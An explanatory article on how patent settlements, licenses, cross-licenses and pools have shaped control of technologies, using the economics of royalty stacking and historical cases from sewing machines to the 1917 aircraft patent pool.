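# How intellectual property settlements have shifted control of strategic technologies

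## What is an intellectual property settlement, and how can it shift control of a technology?

An intellectual property settlement is an agreement or court order that ends a dispute over who may use an invention, a text, software or other intellectual work. Most settlements matter only to the firms that sign them, but a few have reorganised whole industries because the disputed rights covered something every manufacturer needed. In the United States, a 1917 arrangement to share aircraft patents and a series of radio patent agreements beginning in 1919 helped determine who could build each technology and on what terms. Both technologies were strategic because governments depended on them for defence or communications.

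### Patents and the power to stop production

A patent is a legal right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. In the United States it generally expires 20 years after the application date. The US Patent and Trademark Office tells patent owners that a patent does not entitle them to make anything, because an earlier inventor may hold a patent on part of the same product. For example, someone who patents a better brake for a patented bicycle may still need permission from the bicycle's patent holder to build the bicycle.

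According to the US government guide *What is a Patent*, an American patent also has effect only in US territory, and the owner receives it in exchange for disclosing the invention to the public. A foreign rival can therefore read how the invention works and build it wherever the owner has no patent.

Copyright protects the particular expression in a text, image, recording or computer program but not the underlying idea, so a programmer who independently writes different code for the same job does not infringe. It commonly lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. A trade secret is valuable information that a firm takes reasonable steps to keep confidential, such as a manufacturing recipe. It has no fixed term but, unlike a patent, gives no protection against a rival who works out the same thing alone.

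A patent owner who wins in court can ask for money, an injunction (a court order to stop infringing), or both. The threat of an injunction can be worth far more than the invention, and Shapiro (2001), in *Navigating the Patent Thicket*, attributed this to when the manufacturer learns of the patent. A manufacturer who learns of it while designing a product can often invent around it cheaply, so the owner cannot ask for much. Once the factory is running, the manufacturer faces a redesign, a halt in production and liability for units already sold. The owner can then demand a royalty (a payment for permission to use the patent) that reflects the cost of stopping, which economists call hold-up.

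A patent owner's leverage in settlement talks depends on how readily judges grant injunctions. The US appeals court for patents used to apply a general rule that courts should grant an injunction against an infringer except in unusual cases. Since the U.S. Supreme Court's 2006 decision in *eBay Inc. v. MercExchange, L.L.C.*, the owner has had to show that it suffered irreparable injury, that money would not make up for it, that the balance of hardships favours an injunction, and that the injunction would not harm the public interest. Injunctions then became rarer. Christian Helmers and Brian Love found only a modest and mixed effect on venture-backed firms founded between 2002 and 2005, although critics had expected inventive startups to suffer (Comparative Patent Remedies, *Helmers and Love on Injunctions and Venture Capital*, 2026).

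In February 2026 the Justice Department and the USPTO filed a statement supporting the availability of injunctions for patent owners that make no products. They filed it in the case of one such owner, Collision Communications, which had won $445 million in damages from Samsung. *Collision Communications' injunction bid against Samsung fails despite USPTO, DOJ support* (Robertson, 2026) reports that the judge refused the injunction in May but accepted that such owners can suffer irreparable harm. Collision has appealed. Mullin (2026), in *The Justice Department Wants To Give Patent Trolls More Power*, makes the hold-up argument, objecting that a patent on one feature of a phone should not endanger the whole product line. Europe's Unified Patent Court, open since 2023, grants injunctions almost automatically, according to the study by Stefania Fusco and Valerio Sterzi in Comparative Patent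 Remedies' *Fusco and Sterzi on Patent Injunctions in Europe* (2026). An owner with patents in both Europe and the United States may therefore have much more bargaining power in one court than in the other.

### How patents relate to one another

Whether a settlement helps or harms the public depends heavily on how its patents relate to each other. *Blunt Machetes in the Patent Thicket* (Clarkson and Newberg, 2017) uses a standard classification of these relationships. Patents block each other when neither owner can make the product without the other's permission. Usually one patent covers a machine broadly and the other covers an improvement to it, so the improver cannot build the machine and the original inventor cannot add the improvement. Complementary patents are worth more in combination, and economists generally count blocking patents among them. Substitute patents cover different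 ways to do the same job, so a manufacturer needs only one. Independent patents are unrelated. A patent thicket is a dense overlap of rights in which a manufacturer needs permission from many owners.

Whether patents compete or block each other can be disputed. In the 1990s Summit and VISX, two makers of lasers for eye surgery, put their patents into a joint licensing arrangement. The Federal Trade Commission, a US antitrust agency, challenged it in 1998 on the ground that the patents competed. The companies insisted that the patents blocked each other. They settled within months, and the arrangement ended without a ruling on who was right. Joshua Newberg, who had worked on the case for the Commission, later wrote that the arrangement might have been good for competition.

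### How a dispute can end

If a court finds a patent invalid, anyone may use the invention, but the parties often settle before the court decides. The simplest settlement is a license, in which the owner promises not to sue and the user usually pays a royalty. The license may be exclusive, or the owner may keep the right to license others. It may be limited to one country. It may also carry a field-of-use restriction, which allows the invention only for a named purpose, so that one firm may use a circuit in telephones while another may use it in broadcasting.

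In a cross-license, patent owners license each other. Intel and IBM, for example, exchanged rights to most of their portfolios, including patents they would obtain in later years. Such deals often include a single payment to make up for the difference in strength between the portfolios, but no royalty per unit. Shapiro, who discloses that he had worked for Intel, thinks these deals serve the public well because each firm can then design and price its products freely. At hearings that the US antitrust agencies describe in *Antitrust Analysis of Portfolio Cross-Licensing Agreements and Patent Pools*, some participants warned that existing cross-licenses make it harder for a newcomer to get past the many overlapping patents. Others answered that established firms generally license anyone who asks, and that entrants soon develop patents of their own.

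A patent pool makes the patents of several owners available together on common terms, sometimes only to members and sometimes to anyone who pays. A merger puts all the rights inside one company. Before merging, each party has usually told a judge that it does not infringe the other's patents, which is good evidence that the two could have competed. A patent owner can also pay a challenger to stay out of the market. Abbott Laboratories reportedly paid the generic drug maker Geneva $4.5 million a month to delay a cheaper version of Hytrin, its blood pressure drug, though Abbott maintained that the deal was lawful. Such a deal can benefit both companies at the expense of patients, who have no say in it.

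The state can intervene through a consent decree or a compulsory license. A consent decree is a court order, agreed by the parties, that ends a lawsuit without a full trial. When the government is the plaintiff, the decree can oblige a company to license firms that took no part in the case. A compulsory license is one that the state or a court requires the owner to grant, normally in return for payment. American law also lets the government use any patented invention for its own needs without permission, provided it compensates the owner.

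### What control consists of

To control a technology is to hold one or more of four powers, and a settlement can hand them to different people.

The most basic form of control is the power to decide who may make the product, which depends on who receives a license and for what uses. The power to decide who may enter the market is separate. Two established firms that cross-license can both keep manufacturing, but a third firm gains nothing unless one of them is willing, and free under the contract, to license it too. Individual owners may each set their own royalties, or the settlement may give that power to a pool's managers, an arbitrator or a judge. A right to a license is worth little if whoever sets the royalties can make them higher than the licensee can pay.

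Finally, someone decides whether firms abroad may use the technology and whether their products may enter the country. Import bans and territorial limits in licenses each control part of this access. According to IPWatchdog's *DOJ and USPTO File Statement Backing Injunctions for NPEs* (2026), the DOJ and USPTO, which supported injunctions, have also urged the US International Trade Commission to treat exclusion as the presumptive remedy. The commission can keep infringing goods out of the country. An American patent cannot stop a foreign company from building and selling the product entirely abroad. To do that, the patent owner needs foreign patents, secrecy, or a government willing to restrict exports.

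### Two owners can charge more than one

The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot worked out the central economic problem in 1838, using the example of brass, which requires both copper and zinc. If one monopolist sells the copper and another sells the zinc, brass costs more than if a single monopolist sold both, and the same logic applies to patents.

Suppose demand for a product is Q = 100 − P, where P is the price and Q is the number of units sold. Manufacturing costs nothing and manufacturers compete, so the price equals the total royalty per unit. A single owner of all the necessary patents collects P × (100 − P), which is highest at a price of 50. At that price, buyers purchase 50 units and the owner earns 2,500.

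Now suppose A and B each own one of two indispensable patents. If each charged 25, the price would again be 50 and each would earn 1,250. But if A charges 26, the price rises to 51, sales fall to 49, and A earns 1,274, a gain of 24. B, still charging 25, earns 1,225, a loss of 25. Together they earn less, but A has no reason to care about B's loss, and B has the same incentive to raise its price.

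A's best royalty is a = (100 − b)/2 when B charges b, and B's is b = (100 − a)/2 when A charges a. Both conditions hold only when each charges 33.3, which makes the price 66.7 and sales 33.3. Each owner earns about 1,111, for a total of 2,222, less than the 2,500 a single owner would have made. The price is also a third higher than a single owner would have charged, and buyers get a third fewer units.

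Adding more owners makes the problem, known as royalty stacking, worse. With n owners, each charges 100/(n + 1), so nine owners push the price to 90, sell 10 units and share 900. Shapiro shows more generally that n owners produce n times the monopoly markup, but his formula uses buyers' price sensitivity at the higher price. On a straight-line demand curve, buyers become more sensitive as the price rises, so two owners here charge a combined 66.7 rather than 100.

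If A and B pool their patents and charge 50 for the package, buyers and owners both gain, which is the economic case for letting rivals cooperate.

### When the same pool is a cartel

The outcome changes if either patent alone is enough to make the product. If A charges 20, B can take every customer by charging 19, and A can answer with 18. Competition drives the royalty toward zero, and buyers take close to 100 units. A pool of the two patents would restore the price to 50 and cut sales in half, though its contract may have exactly the same wording as the one that helped everybody in the previous case. *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement* (Bittlingmayer 1988) calls pooling competing patents on terms that imitate price-fixing the most flagrant abuse of such agreements.

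Most patents lie between the extremes. *Public Policy toward Patent Pools* (Lerner and Tirole, 2008) proposes letting each member also license its patent outside the pool, a safeguard that does not require regulators to know where the patents lie. In the example, suppose a manufacturer can design around either patent, but not both at once, at a cost of 10 a unit. If the owners price separately, neither can charge more than 10, so the total is 20. A pool that forbids outside licenses can charge 50. If outside licenses are allowed, A can offer its patent for 39, and a manufacturer who takes it and designs around B's pays 49 in all. B can make a similar offer, so the pool's price cannot stay above 20. If both patents are indispensable, the safeguard does no harm, because two separate licenses would cost 66.7 in total and everyone prefers the pool at 50.

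Cross-licenses can also hide a cartel. Two manufacturers with blocking patents might agree to pay each other 25 for every unit they sell. At the monopoly price of 50, they split the market and the payments cancel out, so the deal looks harmless. But a firm that cuts its price to 49 to take a sale from its rival pays 25 in royalty and loses the 25 the rival would have paid. This leaves it 1 worse off on that sale, so the price stays at 50. Jeon and Lefouili (2018) showed in *Cross-licensing and competition* that unrestricted two-party deals can sustain the monopoly outcome even in a market with many competing firms. A royalty-free cross-license avoids the problem.

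### Counting the deals

Collective agreements also reduce the number of deals that patent owners and licensees need. If each of n patent owners needs a deal with every other, they need n(n − 1)/2 deals in total, because each owner has n − 1 partners and each deal involves two owners. Three owners need three deals, and ten need 45. The pool for MPEG-2, a standard for compressing digital video, had 27 members when Merges (2014) examined it, so they would have needed 351 separate deals with one another. The pool also had 1,459 licensees, who would have needed another 39,393 agreements to deal separately with every owner.

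Merges estimates that a pool of this kind saves at least about $465 million. This estimate is less reliable than the counts because Merges sets the cost of each deal between members at $500,000, roughly the cost of an average patent lawsuit, and assumes that every licensee would have bargained with every owner. Merges also combines the membership of one video pool with the licensee numbers of another.

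A pool does not entirely remove the bargaining problem, because owners still have to agree to join. When every patent is indispensable, the last owner to sign has the strongest position, so each has a reason to wait. Holding out can also fail. Lucent kept two arguably essential patents out of the MPEG-2 pool, and Lerner and Tirole report that it made far less from licensing than it had expected.

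## What happened when rivals settled without the government?

The American inventor Elias Howe patented a sewing machine in 1846 but could not raise the money to manufacture it. Ten years later, the country's leading sewing machine makers needed his patent so badly that he could set conditions for joining their patent pool, so he gained more from holding out than Lucent later did. They reached that agreement without the government, as did rivals in telephones, automobiles, computers and microchips over the following century. Who could enter each industry afterwards depended on the terms the rivals had agreed to.

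### Sewing machines: a fee on every machine

Howe's patent covered a needle with its eye near the point, combined with a shuttle that carried a second thread. Together they made a stitch that did not unravel. Isaac Singer began selling a more practical machine that used the same combination in 1850. Howe sued, and by 1853 Singer's main competitors had taken licenses.

Singer tried to defeat the patent by finding an earlier inventor. Walter Hunt had worked on a machine with the same needle and shuttle in 1834 but had never applied for a patent. Singer paid for Hunt to rebuild it from rusty fragments, and Hunt applied in 1853. The Commissioner of Patents accepted that Hunt had come first but ruled in 1854 that he had abandoned the invention by leaving it unused for 18 years. A Boston judge then issued an injunction against firms selling Singer's machines. Singer settled that July, apparently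 for $15,000 plus $25 on every future machine.

The deal between Howe and Singer made things worse for the rest of the industry. They announced it with a warning that rival machines infringed their patents. Other manufacturers, who held patents on other necessary parts, sued too. Singer's company was soon defending more than 20 lawsuits, and the testimony in one case ran to 3,575 pages.

In October 1856 a trial brought most of the main patent owners to Albany, New York. Orlando Potter, a lawyer and the president of the manufacturer Grover & Baker, proposed that they pool their patents. Singer's company and a third manufacturer, Wheeler & Wilson, agreed. Howe, who lived on royalties and had less to gain from ending the lawsuits, refused until the others promised him $5 for every machine sold in the United States and $1 for every machine exported. They also promised to license at least 24 manufacturers,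 which would give Howe more machines to collect royalties on.

The manufacturers paid the pool, known as the Sewing Machine Combination, $15 per machine. The pool put some of the money into a fund for lawsuits, paid Howe a special royalty, and divided the rest among its four members. Singer had been paying Howe alone $25 per machine. On a $125 Singer machine, the charge fell from 20 percent of the price to 12 percent and now covered all four members' patents.

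The fee also discouraged price cuts, as per-unit payments between cross-licensed rivals can. A member that cut its price to win a customer from another manufacturer owed the pool another $15 for that sale, while the total to be shared stayed the same. The pool's rules did not fix prices, but critics alleged that its members did. A fire destroyed the records that might have shown whether the critics were right.

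All four members had to approve each license, and they usually did unless the applicant wanted to copy a member's own machine. The common fund paid for lawsuits against unlicensed manufacturers, and ABA Journal's *Sept. 10 1846 the sewing machine patent war* describes the pool as "both feared and despised". Some defendants argued unsuccessfully in court that the fund was oppressive. Clarkson and Newberg suggest that the pool escaped any direct challenge to its legality because the United States did not yet enforce antitrust rules.

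The members cut the fee to $7 in 1860 and Howe's royalty to $1, according to Fiddlebase's *The Sewing Machine "Combination"*. Howe left in 1867, when his extended 1846 patent expired, having earned more than $2 million. The manufacturers kept the pool going until 1877 using Bachelder's patent, which Singer's company had bought and the Patent Office had extended twice. Newcomers therefore had to pay for ten years after the patent behind the original dispute expired. Economists have since tested statistically whether the pool slowed invention.

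### The telephone: each side leaves the other's business

Western Union, which dominated the American telegraph business, began offering telephones in competition with the Bell company in the late 1870s. It already had poles and rights of way across the country, and it controlled patents from the inventors Elisha Gray, Amos Dolbear and Thomas Edison. Its service overtook Bell's in New York and Chicago. The Bell company held Alexander Graham Bell's patents, the first of them granted in March 1876. In 1878 it sued Peter Dowd, a Western Union agent, for infringement.

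Western Union gave up before the court ruled. Its lawyer, Gifford, had become convinced that Bell was the first inventor and that none of the company's defences would work, according to his testimony, which Colt (1900) quotes in an opinion on a later dispute over the settlement. Beauchamp (2010) writes in *Who Invented the Telephone?* that Western Union withdrew to concentrate on threats to its telegraph business. Both explanations are probably right, since a company whose main business is threatened has little reason to keep paying for a lawsuit it expects to lose.

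Bell and Western Union first discussed forming a company they would own jointly, but those talks had failed by midsummer 1879. They then based their settlement on a smaller deal made by Ormes, who held Bell's license for seven southern states. He had arranged to pay Western Union $1 a year for each telephone in use there if Western Union left the territory. The companies extended the idea to the whole country and signed on November 10, 1879.

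Western Union promised to stop making, renting and using telephones, with a few exceptions. It also gave Bell an exclusive license to its telephone patents and agreed to pass on telephone inventions it acquired later. Its exchanges in 55 cities went to Bell, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Patent Scope, Not Invention, Decided the American Telephone Market*. In return, Western Union would receive 20 percent of Bell's telephone rentals for 17 years and pay 20 percent of the cost of patent lawsuits. The two companies now shared an interest in defeating anyone else who challenged the patents.

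The standard rental was $10 a year for a single telephone. If the telephone was on an exchange that Bell partly owned, Western Union received 20 percent of the $7 left after a 30 percent commission, or $1.40 a year. Beauchamp says Western Union received a minority stake in telephone operations, but the contract that Colt quotes gave it a royalty and no shares. The difference mattered because Bell began taking stock in local telephone companies as well as rent. Western Union and its associates sued for 20 percent of that stock, and the case was still in court in 1900.

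The contract also protected Western Union's telegraph business. Customers could talk to each other over Bell's lines, but Bell could not let anyone use the lines connecting its exchanges to send business messages, market prices or news for sale in competition with Western Union. Bell had to pass telegraph messages to Western Union where it could, for a 15 percent commission. Only Western Union could use telephones to collect and deliver telegrams.

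This last term kept out rival telegraph companies, and several courts refused to enforce it. In *State v. Delaware & A. Telegraph & Telephone Co.* (1891), the federal circuit court in Delaware heard a complaint from Postal Telegraph, whose Wilmington office could not get a telephone on the same terms as Western Union. The judge ruled that a telephone company, like a railway, served the public and had to treat its customers equally. A patent did not excuse it from that duty, so the exclusive arrangement was void.

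As part of its settlement with Bell, Western Union gave up the claims that Gray, Dolbear and Edison had invented the telephone before Bell. The Bell company then sued a much smaller competitor in the same Boston court and put the evidence from the Dowd case into the record. In 1881 the judge held that Bell had discovered the art of sending speech by electricity, so the patent covered even telephones built quite differently from his. The company later filed about 600 infringement suits. The Supreme Court upheld its patents in 1888 by four votes to three, which suggests that Western Union's case may not have been as hopeless as Gifford thought.

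The two main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and thousands of independent companies entered the business. By 1904 they ran 6,150 exchanges, while Bell ran 1,514. The historian Beauchamp argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Telephone's Rise Was Shaped by Courts and Lobbying, Not Just Wires* that the division was still beneficial because it let the telephone develop independently of the telegraph. Western Union might well have held the telephone back to protect its telegrams. But Bell did not need a telephone monopoly to be independent of Western Union, and the rush of new companies in the 1890s suggests that many towns had been waiting for service.

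### Automobiles: from a licensing association to free exchange

George Selden, a patent lawyer in Rochester, New York, applied for a patent on a petrol-driven vehicle in 1879 and received it in 1895, when others were already building cars. The Electric Vehicle Company acquired the rights and began suing manufacturers. In 1903 the company and the manufacturers settled by creating the Association of Licensed Automobile Manufacturers, which would license the patent to car makers.

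The association's fee was far lower than the sewing machine pool's. Barnett (2016), in *The Anti-Commons Revisited*, puts it at 1.25 percent of a car's price, or $12.50 on a $1,000 car, falling to 0.8 percent, or $8, in 1907. But the association could choose its licensees, and in 1903 it rejected Henry Ford's new company, partly on the ground that Ford had not shown competence as a manufacturer. Barnett points out that Ford's two earlier car businesses had failed and that buyers worried about unreliable makers, but the people judging Ford's competence would also have to compete with him.

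Ford built cars without a license and fought the lawsuit that followed. In 1909 the trial court read the patent extremely broadly and upheld it. The appeal opinion, *Columbia Motor Car Co. v. C. A. Duerr & Co.* (Noyes, 1911), quotes a description of the patent as covering "every modern car driven in any way by petroleum vapor". But the trial judge did not stop Ford's production, and Ford posted a bond to cover possible damages and kept building cars during the appeal.

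The appeals court ruled in January 1911 that the patent was valid but that Ford had not infringed it. Selden had described a car with an engine based on George Brayton's work. Ford and nearly every other manufacturer used engines based on Nikolaus Otto's work, so they did not need a license under the patent.

Barnett argues that the patent had done little harm in the meantime. Between 1903 and 1911, 69 firms entered the industry, and the number of active firms rose from 24 to 53. Ford's revenue grew throughout the lawsuit, and the company introduced the Model T in 1908. The association also helped standardise parts, which made mass production easier.

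These figures show that the patent did not stop the industry from growing. They are weaker evidence that the association's power to exclude firms was harmless, because so many firms ignored it. Licensed manufacturers had only about 45 percent of the market in 1908. The association had tried to keep out Ford, which made the Model T. If Ford had obeyed, the association would have cost car buyers much more than 1.25 percent.

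Through the manufacturers' trade body, the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, 79 founding members agreed in 1915 to let each other use their patents without paying royalties. An owner could ask for an exceptional patent to be appraised, and could then charge for it. Ford did not join, but offered its patents free to any company that would do the same in return.

The formal agreement lapsed in 1956, but according to Barnett, American car makers still rarely sued each other over patents until at least the early 1970s. They charged low royalties and tolerated some copying.

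### Computers: IBM and Sperry Rand share what they know

Sperry Rand owned the rights to ENIAC, the electronic computer that J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly had completed for the US Army in 1945. Their 1947 patent application was still pending in the mid-1950s, when Sperry Rand was suing IBM under the antitrust laws. The two companies were the largest American computer makers, and each held patents that the other could use.

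IBM was looking for ways to challenge Eckert and Mauchly's patents. In 1954 one of its patent lawyers approached John Atanasoff, a physicist who had built an electronic calculating machine at Iowa State College before the war and had shown it to Mauchly. In August 1956 IBM settled with Sperry Rand, which owned the patents. The two companies licensed each other's patents and agreed to exchange technical information, so IBM no longer had a reason to pursue Atanasoff's story.

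No other computer maker was part of the exchange. The patent office granted the ENIAC patent in 1964, and Sperry Rand demanded royalties from the rest of the industry. American patents then lasted 17 years from grant, so this one would have run until 1981, 36 years after the machine was finished.

Honeywell, a smaller computer maker, went to court in 1967 instead of paying. In *Honeywell v. Sperry Rand* (1973), federal judge Earl Larson struck down the ENIAC patent. He found that ENIAC had been in use for more than a year before Eckert and Mauchly applied, longer than American law allowed, and that they had derived basic ideas from Atanasoff.

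Larson also found that the 1956 agreement had in effect merged the two companies' technology and unreasonably restrained trade. A large part of the problem was that the companies shared unpatented know-how, which a competitor could not obtain even if it paid for every patent. Honeywell won no damages on this point because it had sued too late. By the time Larson ruled, the agreement was 17 years old and IBM had long dominated the industry.

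### Microchips: two licenses instead of one

Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor invented versions of the integrated circuit within months of each other in 1958 and 1959. Kilby put all the parts of a circuit into one piece of semiconductor, but his first versions joined them with fine wires that workers attached by hand. Noyce's design connected the parts with metal lines laid over an insulating layer, which made mass production practical. Both companies applied for patents in 1959 and spent most of the next decade arguing over who had priority.

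In the summer of 1966, the companies agreed to license each other, each accepting that the other had some claim to the invention. They therefore no longer depended on the result of the patent dispute. A Patent Office board decided for Kilby in 1967, but an appeals court reversed that decision in Noyce's favour in 1969, largely because Kilby had not clearly stated in his application that the metal would stick to the insulating layer.

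Other chip makers now had to get a license from both companies. In *The Chip*, T. R. Reid puts the usual royalty at 2 to 4 percent of a licensee's profits from integrated circuits. A 1956 consent decree had already opened AT&T's transistor patents, so newcomers could get the underlying technology at an affordable price. Intel entered the business in 1968 and Advanced Micro Devices in 1969.

The royalties stayed modest, even though two owners who license separately have a reason to charge more in total than a pool would, as Cournot's brass example showed. One likely reason is that neither owner could be sure of its patent while the appeals continued, so a licensee who found the price too high could threaten to join the litigation. Many licensees also had their own patents to trade.

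In Japan, where the government restricted foreign-owned factories, Texas Instruments instead used its patent to gain entry to the market. It withheld licenses from Japanese chip makers while it sought permission to manufacture there. In 1968 the government let it set up a joint venture with Sony, and in return Texas Instruments agreed to license the Japanese manufacturers.

### Dividing a market, charging for entry and opening an industry

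Only the telephone settlement clearly divided a market. The competition ended because Western Union promised to withdraw and backed that promise with an exclusive license that included its future telephone inventions. The royalty mattered less, since Bell could have paid Western Union 20 percent and still faced it as a competitor. If Western Union had licensed its patents to Bell and kept its exchanges, many cities would have had two telephone companies in the 1880s.

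The sewing machine pool, the Selden association, and Texas Instruments and Fairchild all charged for entry, but the size of the fee is a poor guide to how open these industries were. The sewing machine pool charged about 12 percent of the price of a Singer and had promised to license at least 24 manufacturers, while the Selden association charged about 1 percent and turned away Henry Ford. The pool was more open because of Howe, who had no factory and so earned more when more manufacturers entered. Manufacturers who control admission may prefer to have fewer competitors.

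The agreement between IBM and Sperry Rand is harder to classify. It belongs mainly with the settlements that made companies pay to enter the market, because Sperry Rand wanted to charge others for the ENIAC patent. But the two largest firms also exchanged know-how privately, which gave them an advantage that other companies couldn't buy.

The 1915 automobile agreement did the most to open an industry. Its members charged each other nothing for most patents, so they had no royalty income to protect and no per-car payments to discourage price cuts. The 1911 ruling also helped by leaving no one with a patent on the whole car. Each manufacturer had more to gain from using 78 other companies' patents than from charging for its own.

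Private agreements of this kind are common. Barnett counts at least 105 pools and similar arrangements formed in the United States since 1900, 83 of them with fewer than ten members, and concludes that markets usually solve their own patent disputes. The count supports the claim that rivals can often reach a deal, but it doesn't show how often they failed to, because it leaves out disputes that never produced an agreement. Outsiders may also still do badly when rivals reach a deal, as Bell's competitors did.

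A settlement can also protect a doubtful patent by buying off the company best able to challenge it. Western Union stopped contesting Bell's patent in 1879, and IBM lost its reason to investigate ENIAC in 1956. Ford asked for a license to Selden's patent in 1903. If the association had granted one, Ford would have had little reason to spend eight years in court, and car makers might have kept paying for the patent until it expired in 1912.

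## How did the aircraft patent pool of 1917 come about, and who gained from it?

American aircraft makers formed their 1917 patent pool under government pressure, modelling it on the car makers' agreement of 1915. The government was about to order thousands of aircraft, and Congress had just given it the power to take the most important patents from their owners. The pool ended an eight-year dispute between the Wright brothers' company and the manufacturer Glenn Curtiss. It lasted until 1975, when its members agreed to give it up to settle an antitrust suit.

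### A patent on keeping an aircraft level

Wilbur and Orville Wright applied for their patent in March 1903, nearly nine months before their first powered flight, and received it in May 1906. It covered a way to stop an aircraft from tipping over sideways. The Wrights had watched buzzards twist their wings in flight and built a mechanism that warped the two sides of the wings in opposite directions, so that one side lifted more than the other. Some of the patent's claims added a rear rudder that worked with the wings. Bittlingmayer explains that the Wrights claimed any system that moved the "lateral margins", or outer edges, of the wings in opposite directions, not only one that twisted them.

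Curtiss, a motorcycle racer and engine builder, came to aviation through a group that Alexander Graham Bell had formed. The group knew about the Wright patent but had doubts about wing warping. Bell suggested ailerons, hinged flaps that French builders had already used, and Curtiss flew with them in 1908. He formed a company with Augustus Herring in March 1909. By August the Wrights were suing it, according to ABA Journal's *Wright brothers awarded patent on flying machine*. By 1915 every aircraft used ailerons instead of wing warping, so the Wright patent was worth little unless it also covered ailerons.

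The courts ruled that Curtiss had infringed the Wrights' patent. John Hazel, a federal judge in western New York, ordered him to stop infringing in January 1910, but Curtiss posted a bond and an appeals court suspended the order that June. In a parallel case against the French aviator Louis Paulhan, the defence argued that his aircraft had no device that automatically set the rudder to balance the wings. Hand (1910), in *Wright Co. v. Paulhan*, still sided with the Wrights. After the full trial of the Curtiss case, Hazel (1913), in *Wright Co. v. Herring-Curtiss Co.*, again found infringement.

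On January 13, 1914, the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, in *Wright Co. v. Herring-Curtiss Co* (1914), upheld that ruling in a few paragraphs. It regarded the Wrights as pioneers of practical flight and therefore read their claims generously. Curtiss's pilots used the rudder together with the ailerons only during parts of a flight, but the judges held that "a machine that infringes part of the time is an infringement". A manufacturer therefore could not escape liability just because its pilots usually flew the aircraft differently.

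Curtiss found another way to delay enforcement of the Wright patent. Henry Ford put him in touch with W. Benton Crisp, the lawyer who had fought Selden's automobile patent for Ford, and Crisp had him slightly change how the pilot controlled the ailerons. No court had ruled on the new arrangement, so the Wright Company had to sue again in November 1914, and Curtiss kept building aircraft while the second case dragged on. The Wright Company was losing the market even though its patent had won in court. Barnett reports that between 1909 and 1917 it sold 26 aircraft to the American military, while Curtiss sold 232.

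### The bill arrives

Orville Wright, the surviving brother, sold his company in October 1915 to a group of New York investors. They paid between $250,000 and $500,000 for the patent, according to *The Patent Pool*, a history on a website about the Wright brothers. The company then merged with the aircraft builder Glenn Martin's company to become Wright-Martin. In 1916 it reportedly tried to end the dispute by merging with Curtiss as well, but dropped the plan for fear of the antitrust laws.

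On December 18, 1916, Wright-Martin wrote to the major American manufacturers asking for 5 percent of the cost of each new aircraft, with a minimum of $10,000 a year. The minimum mattered most to small companies. If an aircraft cost $10,000, a manufacturer selling 20 a year would owe $10,000, or 5 percent of their cost. A manufacturer selling five would owe the same amount, or 20 percent.

Bittlingmayer instead describes a demand for $1,000 per aircraft, which some manufacturers paid. The two accounts may describe the same demand, since $1,000 is 5 percent of the price of a $20,000 aircraft, and the minimum also worked out to $1,000 per aircraft for a company that built ten a year.

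The army and navy expected manufacturers to add the royalty to their prices. Orders were growing quickly because of the war in Europe. Curtiss had $6 million in sales in 1915 and $11 million in orders by October 1916.

### Purchase or condemnation

Franklin Roosevelt, then Assistant Secretary of the Navy, wrote to the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) on January 13, 1917, on behalf of the two armed services. He complained of uncertainty about the patents and asked the committee to suggest what to do. Congress had created NACA in 1915 to direct research into flight. NACA had no authority over the aircraft business, but Charles Walcott, who led its executive committee, was a skilled politician.

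Walcott wrote to President Wilson on February 5, named the Wright patent as the main problem, and suggested that the government acquire the troublesome patents by purchase or condemnation. Condemnation, which governments also use to take land for roads, forces owners to give up property in return for compensation. Congress added a clause to a naval spending bill letting the secretaries of war and the navy obtain basic aircraft patents in this way, and set aside $1 million to do so. The bill became law on March 4.

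The government already had the right to use patented inventions for its own needs, but the new clause covered aircraft for "governmental and civil purposes". If the government had condemned the Wright patent, Wright-Martin could have lost its royalties from private buyers as well.

On March 23 NACA proposed a pool with a royalty of 1.25 percent, a quarter of what Wright-Martin had asked for. The manufacturers resisted. Then, in April, the United States entered the war. According to the Manufacturers Aircraft Association's *Aircraft Year Book* (1919), American officials first planned to build 3,000 aircraft, which the existing manufacturers said they could supply. After British and French missions arrived, the figure rose to 20,000.

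Officials now wanted car makers to build aircraft and engines too. The car makers had learned from the Selden case how long a patent suit could last, and they were wary of contracts that might draw them into another. The yearbook is the pool's own account of why the industry needed the pool. Katznelson and Howells (2015), in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, argue that manufacturers faced no patent barrier in a market the government dominated.

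A committee of six, including Crisp, took two weeks to draft an agreement. Wright-Martin held out for higher royalties but gave way under the threat of condemnation. According to *The Patent Pool*, Wright-Martin and Curtiss accepted in June and immediately received government contracts worth millions of dollars. Other manufacturers followed, and on July 24, 1917, they incorporated the Manufacturers Aircraft Association to run the pool.

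### What the members signed

Members licensed their aircraft patents, initially about 130, to one another. The agreement covered the structure of the aircraft but excluded engines and instruments. A company paid $1,000 to join and $200 for every aircraft it built. The members also dropped all claims against one another for past infringement. Curtiss gained most from this, because since 1909 his company had been selling aircraft that the courts said infringed.

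The $200 went to three recipients. On an order for 1,000 aircraft the split was:

| Recipient | Per aircraft | On 1,000 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Wright-Martin | $135 | $135,000 |
| Curtiss | $40 | $40,000 |
| The association | $25 | $25,000 |
| Total | $200 | $200,000 |

At $1,000 per aircraft, Wright-Martin would have collected $1 million on the same order, more than seven times as much. At 5 percent of an assumed price of $10,000, it would have collected $500,000. Under the pool, a small manufacturer building five aircraft in its first year paid $2,000, including the joining fee, instead of the $10,000 minimum in Wright-Martin's letter.

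Wright-Martin's payments were to stop when it had received $2 million or when its patent expired in 1923, whichever came first. Curtiss would then receive $175 per aircraft instead of $40, until it too had received $2 million or its patent expired in 1933. That patent, granted in 1916, described a flying boat with wing flaps, and Curtiss used it to claim a royalty on every aircraft.

The caps mattered because the government was planning such large orders. On an order of 20,000 aircraft at the original rates, Wright-Martin would have reached its $2 million cap after the first 14,815. Curtiss would have received about $593,000 on those and $907,000 on the remaining 5,185, or $1.5 million in all. With $500,000 for the association, the total would have been $4 million. At $1,000 per aircraft, Wright-Martin alone would have collected $20 million.

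Wright-Martin and Curtiss also did better than they might have expected under the condemnation law. Congress had set aside $1 million for all the patents, while the pool let the two companies draw up to $4 million between them. A court might have awarded them more than $1 million, but only after a long case.

The $200 fee discouraged price cuts much less than the sewing machine pool's fee had, because it was only 2 percent of the price of a $10,000 aircraft.

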